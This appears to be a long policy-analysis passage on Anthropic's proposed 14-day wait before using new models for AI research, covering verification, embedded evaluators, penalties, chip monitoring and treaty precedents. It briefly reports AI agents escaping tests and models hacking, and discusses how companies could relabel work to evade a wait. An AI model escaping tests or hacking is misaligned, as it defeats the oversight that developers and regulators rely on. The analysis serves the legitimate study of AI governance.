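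Häggström acknowledges that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, but objects that Anthropic will not adopt one without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and he wants developers to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Someone who shares Amodei's belief that careful developers can make the risk very small will reject that premise, so the two disagree mainly about the danger and only secondarily about the number of days.

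Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that belief in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that Amodei asserts it without argument, as though excellent operations and moderate caution were enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their social and economic effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming, and thinks the company encourages others to race by racing to stay in front so it can set an example. If he is right, a wait of any length helps only if researchers learn something during it that could change what they do next.

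Amodei does not appear to have answered either critic by early December, but he had anticipated part of the complaint. He said that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). He also describes the company's steps as ones it hopes "to formalize over time". This is a fair defence of 14 days as a trial, but not as a lasting limit. In a two-week trial, a company that has never kept its best model from its own researchers will learn things such as which tasks people try to relabel as safety work.

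### Where the waiting period would break

The signal would probably fail first, because Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier and when its training has finished, and neither is obvious. Developers keep training models after the main run and save many intermediate copies, called checkpoints. A company could also improve its models in small steps. If each version were 5% better than the last on some measure, no single step would look significant, but ten would compound to a 63% improvement (1.05¹⁰).

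*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal published three weeks before Amodei's essay, addresses much of this. The waiting period would start when a developer files a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor. Until the wait ended, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule would also compare each model with the last one to complete its wait, not just with the one before. If "substantially more capable" meant 20% better, the fourth of those 5% steps would trigger a new wait.

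In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a trigger that everybody can see. No model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. A release date is much harder to dispute than the end of training. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next one, since every safeguard needed for release is also needed to build a successor. But his rule would create its own incentive to rush. Because the 90 days start only at release, companies would have a reason to release a model before its safeguards are ready, so somebody would have to check them first.

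Anthropic can bear a 14-day wait because it loses no customers and can keep most of its researchers busy, so it has little reason to abandon the rule in a bad month. The wait becomes harder to bear as AI does more of the research, because each day without the best model delays more work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so a long wait that bound only one of them would be much harder to bear.

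For now Anthropic also holds the override, which it can use by ending the experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. For the legal version, Amodei spells out only the agency's power to lengthen the wait. Some power to shorten it would be sensible, for instance if a harmful model were loose and a newly trained one could help stop it. Under annawang's narrow exception, an auditor could release one named checkpoint for one specific incident, and a public body would then have to confirm or revoke the decision. If no such exception is written in advance, a government under pressure would probably improvise a broader one.

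The restart is the simplest part, because the wait ends on a set date. Nobody has to prove that the model is safe, so nobody can prolong the pause by refusing to be satisfied. But if testers found a serious fault on day 13, that would not extend the wait by itself. Someone would have to use another power, such as the authority to block internal use of dangerous models that Amodei wants governments to have, and on day 15 whoever wanted restraint would again have to make the case for it.

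## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's researchers start using the new model before its 14-day wait is over. Most promises to slow down have the same problem. A developer that keeps its promise can't see whether its rivals are keeping theirs, so it has reason to suspect that it alone is losing time.

Imperfect verification can still help. In the stag hunt, with the payoffs used earlier, a developer does best to hold back if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Suppose it puts that chance at one-half. If an inspector who would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time then reports nothing wrong, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. An inspector who caught only half of all cheats would still raise it to two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, a clean report isn't enough to make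 holding back the best choice, and cheating must also be penalised.

### What an inspector would need to see

| Activity | Visibility from outside | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | High, since only dozens of factories do it | Where the chips go after several resales |
| Running a large data centre | High, because of its size and power use | What the chips are computing |
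| A large training run | Moderate | Its purpose, and often its exact size |
| Using a model for AI research | Very low | Almost everything, without the company's own records |

Finishing a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s and roughly 40 megawatts of power. The H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of such data centres from satellite images, partly by looking at the cooling equipment. But the images can't show whether a building is training a new model or serving customers.

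The use of models for AI research is even harder to detect. An inspector can't easily tell an agent improving a developer's training code from one repairing a bank's website without reading records of who used which model for what. Anthropic's waiting period and the AI Futures Project's compute-share plan both limit such use, so both need inspectors inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

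Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only company staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which testers don't see if they receive only the model.

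On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

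These terms are better than the earlier ones under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review entirely, although it redacted nothing.

METR's first assessment with deeper access took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is only about half a year's work for one person, but the public learned from METR that Anthropic might have met its threshold for automated research, five days before the company told investors that it had.

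METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted much of its evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions matter less to a rival deciding whether to hold back than to a lawmaker judging the risk, because the rival mainly needs to know whether Anthropic kept its promise. Leaving out technical details also makes the report less useful to a rival trying to catch up.

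OpenAI has been more restrictive. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company announced pilots with four organisations. Two of them appear below beside METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
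| Access | Internal tools, non-public data and staff interviews | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact, and METR can say that it did | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

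Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. But Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the insides of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

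Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would work badly for checking a slowdown, because a waiting period applies to models the company may not have released. Transluce can send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so for those models the public would depend on the committee to act.

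Funding for evaluators is also unsettled. METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and Transluce is not charging for its pilot. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it has more to lose from a damning report than a charity does.

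### Whether companies can police themselves

Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they watch, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects AI evaluators either to be outmatched or to end up working for the company, because he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

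Industry funding doesn't have to undermine supervision. Bank fees provide most of the funding for one of the main American bank regulators, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners or withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding. Anthropic, by contrast, could end METR's access at any time.

Even government supervisors working inside a company can miss serious problems or fail to stop the ones they find. About 110 examiners from two agencies worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none was stationed in its London office, where traders lost about $6 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who makes a similar point about AI. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves and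 need measurement standards, ways to report failures and a duty on companies to fix them.

The companies' best reply is that they want the same law as their critics. Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would do so. Meanwhile, voluntary pilots could develop the methods that a law would need. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address Karpf's worry about evaluators taking jobs at the company. The self-policing objection is therefore strong against voluntary evaluation as a lasting arrangement, but weaker against a trial.

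Even with legal powers, an evaluator asked whether a model is safe enough would have to rely on judgement. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. It is much easier to check whether researchers used the model before day 14, provided the company keeps honest records. This is an advantage of simple speed limits over promises to keep risk acceptable.

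### A standards body like Wall Street's

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more permanent checking body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

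Frontier companies would fund the AI body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. It would decide which models count as frontier, test them for safety and security, and work with government laboratories on national security. Submitting a model would be voluntary at first, but could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States once the tests had proved effective. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes submission at least 30 days before release, while *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) describes up to 30 days. Under the second version, a company could submit a model the day before release and still comply.

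Altman and Musk called the idea thoughtful, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering such a body under the SEC. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, but in mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing how to create it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

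FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that works with securities lawyers found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the tests mandatory.

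Expulsion from FINRA can put a brokerage out of business, because American brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. A voluntary AI body would lack this power, since a developer that left could carry on as before. Compulsory tests would constrain that developer, but only for models it wanted to sell. Kahn notes that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own use. A company could likewise use an untested model in its own research.

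The federal government, however, has not been a steady alternative. Kahn reports that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. An industry body could offer better pay and more continuity. If the SEC could overrule it and companies could not leave, it would have much of what makes bank supervision work.

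### Checking another country

Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's evaluators work in its laboratories. Proposals for an agreement between states therefore usually begin with chips, which inspectors can count without seeing anyone's models.

The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence mentioned earlier would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the banned level. The limit on unregistered clusters is so low because nobody could spot one from space, since 16 chips use only about as much power as 20 American homes.

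Inspectors would therefore depend on records of who bought which chips, and those records have gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that many chips were all as fast as an H100 and were gathered in one place, they could carry out almost five runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

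Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, which sends back a reply that only that chip can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not which building it is in. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that let customers track their chips' location, but installing it was optional.

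Finding out what the chips are doing takes more work. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole run. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that each fingerprint belongs to a declared run, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. A small sample is enough. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

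Another method is to monitor the traffic between chips. Pre-training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving customers requires much less data exchange. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers to practice problems, which looks more like serving customers. As developers rely more on this kind of training, inspectors will learn less from traffic alone.

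These methods are not ready for a treaty. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat. A year later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking the US government to support developing such tools.

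Governments could already check, with reasonable confidence, an agreement to switch off part of each country's computing power. They can count large data centres and can probably tell whether one is running, because idle chips use little electricity. This cruder limit would be easier to check than one that let the chips run but allowed only certain work, though it would cost more because the same chips serve paying customers.

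### Fines and the power to stop a model

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | None |
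| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |

The three state laws mainly require disclosure. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators accepted amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

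California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. This gives some legal force to a promise that used to depend on reputation. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, California's attorney general could punish a breach. But the company may weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

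Among these authorities, only the European Commission can take a model off the market. As of 4 December 2026, it had not used that power against a frontier developer. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that day that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests from which the companies' agents escaped. If they are right, the Act, though the strongest of these laws, gives the Commission the least power over research, the stage where recursive self-improvement would happen.

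Whether the fines deter anyone depends on what a delay would cost. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, according to Fortune. If holding back a new model for six weeks lost the company 5% of its revenue over that period, the delay would cost $50 billion × 6/52 × 0.05, or about $290 million. A California fine of $1 million, about ten minutes' revenue, would be far too small to make the delay worthwhile, even if the fine were certain.

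The maximum European fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On turnover of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, so avoiding the fine would justify the delay if OpenAI thought it had at least a 19% chance of paying the full amount. But the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If that was half as large, the maximum would be $750 million and the chance would have to be at least 38%. Fast growth therefore weakens the penalty for the companies most likely to be racing.

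An order to withdraw a model could cost the developer far more than a fine, because the developer would lose the European revenue it had hoped to earn. But the order would not affect sales elsewhere or stop the developer from using the model in an American data centre to build the next one.

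## Which design features go with failure

Few attempts to slow AI include serious penalties, yet enforcement is the only design feature that researchers have linked to more effective treaties. Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, and his colleagues spent ten years on the evidence for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They pooled the results of the 82 better studies. More than 250,000 treaties exist, so researchers have tested only a tiny and probably unrepresentative share.

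Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Most others did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to more child labour. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties on subjects such as the environment and human rights more effective. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, say only that it "could" help.

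Treaties that worked did so mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour, rather than through slow changes in law. That offers some hope for statements without legal force, such as the scientists' call against gene-edited babies.

### Responsible Care

The promises of AI companies have a closer precedent in the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Its chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which nobody outside the company had to check.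 One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American law required each facility to report. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the total expected for its size and line of business.

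Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old rate.

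King and Lenox suggest that the programme worked as a smoke screen. Every member could point to the same code, so outsiders found it harder to identify the worst polluters. The companies had also joined to protect the industry's reputation, and a trade association can improve a reputation without fixing the underlying problem. AI companies were in a similar position when they signed the White House Accord, soon after several of them disclosed hacking by their own models.

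Members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. But in 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data up to 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study they found that membership reduced accidents. An accident injures a company's own workers and stops production, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. By analogy, AI companies may be better at keeping promises to stop their agents from misbehaving than promises to slow down.

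### Programmes with outside checks

The chemical industry eventually added outside verifiers. Its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), cited a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on clear and impartial evaluation, and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

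After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. By the time of the Responsible Care study, the institute had twice shown its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the industry had only a few companies, and they barely competed, so they had less reason to cheat than AI developers do.

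*Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, examined ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. It found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than comparable facilities without certification. The standard has no strong penalties, so the audits may have been enough to make a difference. As with Responsible Care, though, companies chose whether to join.

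Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission pollution audits, and normally each chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment with 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the rules for a random half. They assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Outside checks can therefore be nearly worthless or quite effective, depending on who hires the checker. The White House Accord requires an independent auditor but leaves the hiring to each company.

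### Why high compliance can mean little

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a different objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties most of the time and concluded that enforcement matters little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger enforcement.

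The longer a developer promises to wait before using a new model, the larger the penalty needed to deter it from breaking the promise. Suppose the wait is *m* months, each month is worth *v* to the developer, and an inspector would catch a breach with probability *p*. A penalty *F* deters cheating only if *pF* is at least *mv*. If *p* is 80%, a half-month wait needs a penalty equivalent to losing about 0.6 months of progress, and a one-year wait needs one equivalent to losing 15 months. Embarrassment might be a large enough penalty for the half-month wait, but it is unlikely to be enough for the year. If a 14-day wait succeeded, that would therefore be only weak evidence that a long one would succeed on the same terms.

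The same objection applies to the Accord, since the companies had already adopted several of its practices. Anthropic's training delay seems to be a deeper change. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the employees Anthropic moved came from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, the teams that advance frontier models.

### Weak terms as a sign of unwillingness

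Parties that don't want to be bound write weak terms. For example, diplomats deliberately removed the word "negotiate" from the text on autonomous weapons. In such cases, unwillingness explains both the weak design and the later failure, and a stronger draft would only have reduced the number of signatories.

This can make a useless feature look effective. Suppose ten willing groups and ten unwilling ones each make an agreement. Every willing group keeps its agreement and every unwilling one breaks it, whatever the terms. If eight of the willing groups and two of the unwilling ones accept penalties, then eight of the ten agreements with penalties hold, against two of the ten without, so penalties appear to quadruple the success rate even though they had no effect.

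The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Negotiators may insist on inspections and sanctions because they expect cheating, much as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Strict terms would then appear alongside failure even if they helped.

Experiments avoid both problems because the organiser sets the terms. In the poker-chip game, known thresholds led to far more cooperation than random ones, and the students had not chosen which version to play. In Gujarat, too, the researchers decided which auditors worked under the new rules. Design can therefore change behaviour by itself, at least when somebody can impose it, but states and AI companies usually have to agree to the terms first.

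### Ten attempts side by side

In the table below, an attempt "held" if the parties did what it required until its planned end or are still doing so. "Cost" means what the parties whose restraint was needed had to give up. The scientists' call not to build mirror bacteria is missing because nobody can build them yet.

| Attempt | Actors needed | Cost of restraint | Clear threshold | Automatic consequence | Outside check | Penalty | How it ends | Result |
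|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pause letter, 2023 | All leading developers | High | No | No | Proposed only | None | After six months or more | Failed |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | One company | High | No | On paper | No | None | Company can rewrite it | Failed |
| Recombinant DNA halt, 1974 | Many laboratories | Low | Yes | No | No | None | A planned conference | Held |
| Call against gene-edited babies, 2015 | All capable clinics | Low for most | Yes | No | No | Varies by country | Safety and social consensus | Mixed |
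| US pause on virus funding, 2014 | One government | Low for the government | Partly | Yes | By the funder | No new grants | A new policy | Held, with exemptions |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Three states | Rose over time | Yes | No | From abroad | None | At any time | Failed after 34 months |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Three states | Low | Yes | No | From abroad | None | Three months' notice | Held |
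| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries with two-thirds of consumption | Moderate, then fell | Yes | Trade limits on outsiders | Members' reports and air measurements | Trade limits | A year's notice | Held |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | 44 states | High for some | Yes | No | Monitoring network | None in force | Six months' notice | Never took effect |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran and six powers | High for Iran | Yes | Yes | International inspectors | UN sanctions | A party could walk out | Failed |

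Leaving out the mixed case, four attempts held and five failed:

| Feature | Attempts that held (of 4) | Attempts that failed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low or falling cost | 4 | 0 |
| Planned end or notice period | 4 | 2 |
| Penalty | 2 | 1 |
| Clear threshold | 3 | 3 |
| Outside check | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic consequence | 2 | 2 |
| Three or fewer actors | 2 | 2 |

How much the parties had to give up is the only feature that fully separates the attempts that held from those that failed. Biologists kept the 1974 halt without inspectors or penalties because they gave up so little. The Iran deal had almost every protective feature and still broke down. Automatic consequences, small numbers of actors and clear thresholds make no visible difference in these cases, although experiments strongly support clear thresholds and both AI attempts lacked one.

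The second feature is weak exit terms. In three of the five failures, a party could leave at will, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, or rewrite the terms. A notice period gives the others time to object or prepare, so they have less reason to race in secret as a guard against a sudden exit. The difference between the failures and the cases that held is small, though, and the White House could also have lifted its pause on virus funding at any time.

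The pattern for penalties is in the direction Hoffman's study would predict, but it is too weak to add much to that study. A bigger limitation is that the ten cases can't show which features make an expensive restraint last, because none of the expensive restraints in the table held. That is mostly what supporters of slowing AI want to know.

The Montreal Protocol could change this reading, because it is the table's only possible example of good design holding a costly restraint in place. Whether it qualifies depends on how expensive it was to give up CFCs, which varied by country. Sunstein's figures suggest it was cheap for the United States. But the protocol also used its fund and trade limits to change the cost of restraint, and did so more than any other agreement in the table.

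### How far ten cases can be trusted

Seven features with two possible values each can combine in 128 ways, and ten cases cover at most ten of them. If the results were random, a feature present in exactly four of the nine clear cases would have a 1 in 126 chance of matching the four successes. With seven such features, the chance that at least one would match is about 5%.

Hindsight is a worse problem than chance. Anyone coding the cases already knows how they ended, and may judge that a restraint required little sacrifice because people kept it. In some cases, such as the 1974 halt and Anthropic's promise to pause, the size of the sacrifice was clear beforehand. The test moratorium seemed to require little sacrifice in 1958 but a lot by 1961, so its coding depends on the year chosen.

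The choice of cases also matters, because all of them are well known, and famous collapses are easier to find than quiet agreements that nobody broke. An obvious omission is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American reports that Anthropic pointed to agreements of this kind in June 2026 as a loose model for slowing AI. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 under close inspection, and the treaty lasted until 2019. If giving up these missiles counts as a major sacrifice, the treaty would show that two rivals who can inspect each other can keep a demanding promise for three decades. But both had other missiles that could reach many of the same targets, so they may have given up less than it seems.

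How much a party stands to lose may also explain several other columns, because a party with a lot to lose will resist clear thresholds and penalties and will want to be able to withdraw easily. Some of what looks like bad design in the AI cases may therefore just reflect how much frontier developers would lose by stopping.

### What the 2026 measures should lead us to expect

The same features can be scored for two measures whose results are not yet in:

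| Feature | White House Accord | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Actors needed | Six companies | One company |
| Cost of restraint | Low | Low for now |
| Clear threshold | No | No |
| Automatic consequence | No | Yes |
| Outside check | An auditor hired by each company | Possible through METR's access |
| Penalty | None | None |
| How it ends | No terms | Anthropic can drop it |
| Prediction | Companies comply, and none slows down | It holds while cheap, then weakens |

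If this scoring is right, most of the Accord's signatories will have an outside auditor and a board committee by the end of September 2027, a year after they signed, but none will have stopped or postponed a training run because the auditor or committee insisted. The prediction fails if a company publishes an auditor's finding and halts work it would otherwise have continued. It also fails if several companies ignore even these easy steps, since that would mean that being easy is not enough to get a measure adopted.

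The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors hired by the companies will report few serious failures. Evaluators chosen by somebody else could test this by examining the same controls. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". If that committee could assign auditors and publish their findings, the Accord would score better on outside checks. Otherwise the Accord may stand in for law indefinitely, a risk of voluntary commitments that *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) warns about.

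Anthropic's waiting period is a better test because its burden and its design lead to different predictions. It should survive for now because the burden on the company is still light, but its design suggests it should fail early, since there is no penalty for breaking it and the company can end it at will. In the table, burden carries more weight than design, so Anthropic will probably observe the wait for its next few models. Once a new model would at least double the speed of research and a rival is clearly ahead, the company will probably shorten the wait or narrow the range of models and work it covers.

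If Anthropic breaks or drops the wait while keeping it still costs little, cost matters less than the table suggests. If it keeps the full 14 days under heavy pressure, or extends them to 60 without waiting for its rivals, the prediction was too pessimistic. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but its retreat from its 2023 promise is a reason to doubt that it would do so here.

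The wait could also stop having any effect without anyone breaking the rule, if Anthropic classed more and more of its coding agents' work as safety research or routine engineering. Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline counts as recursive self-improvement, and how to classify one that runs experiments and selects the best results. METR could detect such relabelling by checking which model did each piece of research, and whether the share labelled as safety work jumps during each wait.

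A law requiring every American frontier developer to wait the same 14 days should outlast Anthropic's voluntary wait. Much of the disadvantage of waiting comes from rivals who don't wait, so each company would lose less if all of them had to. If companies that had supported the law were lobbying to loosen it within a year, that would count against this prediction and suggest that losing ground to American rivals was never the main disadvantage.
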